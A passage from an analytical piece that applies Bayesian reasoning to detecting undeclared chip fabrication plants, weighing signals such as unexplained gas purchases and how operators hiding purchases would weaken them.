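The first row is close to a blind search for one fab among 1,000 sites. The last row might describe a site that an intelligence agency had already named. The same gas anomaly would hardly justify a visit in the first case, but in the last it would make it more likely than not that the site has a fab.

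Analysts could learn more by ruling out the shared cause than by collecting more signals that depend on it. If they had a reliable list of display plants and the site was not on it, the two signals would raise the probability from 1% to about 93%. This assumes the signals are independent at the remaining sites. New solar factories could create the same problem on a smaller scale.

Another option is to look for a gas that display plants do not use, such as WF₆. Suppose 60% of undeclared fabs would show unexplained purchases of WF₆, compared with 2% of other sites, including display plants. Finding such purchases would multiply the odds that a site is an undeclared fab by 30, raising the probability from 17% to 86%.

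These hit rates apply only if the operator is not trying to hide the gas. If stockpiles, recycling and diversion from declared fabs cut the hit rate of the gas anomaly from 80% to 10%, finding an anomaly would raise the probability only from 1% to 2%, and finding none would lower it only to 0.95%. An operator careful enough to hide gas purchases would probably also choose a site where nobody would notice the tower, such as a steelworks, so both signals could disappear together.
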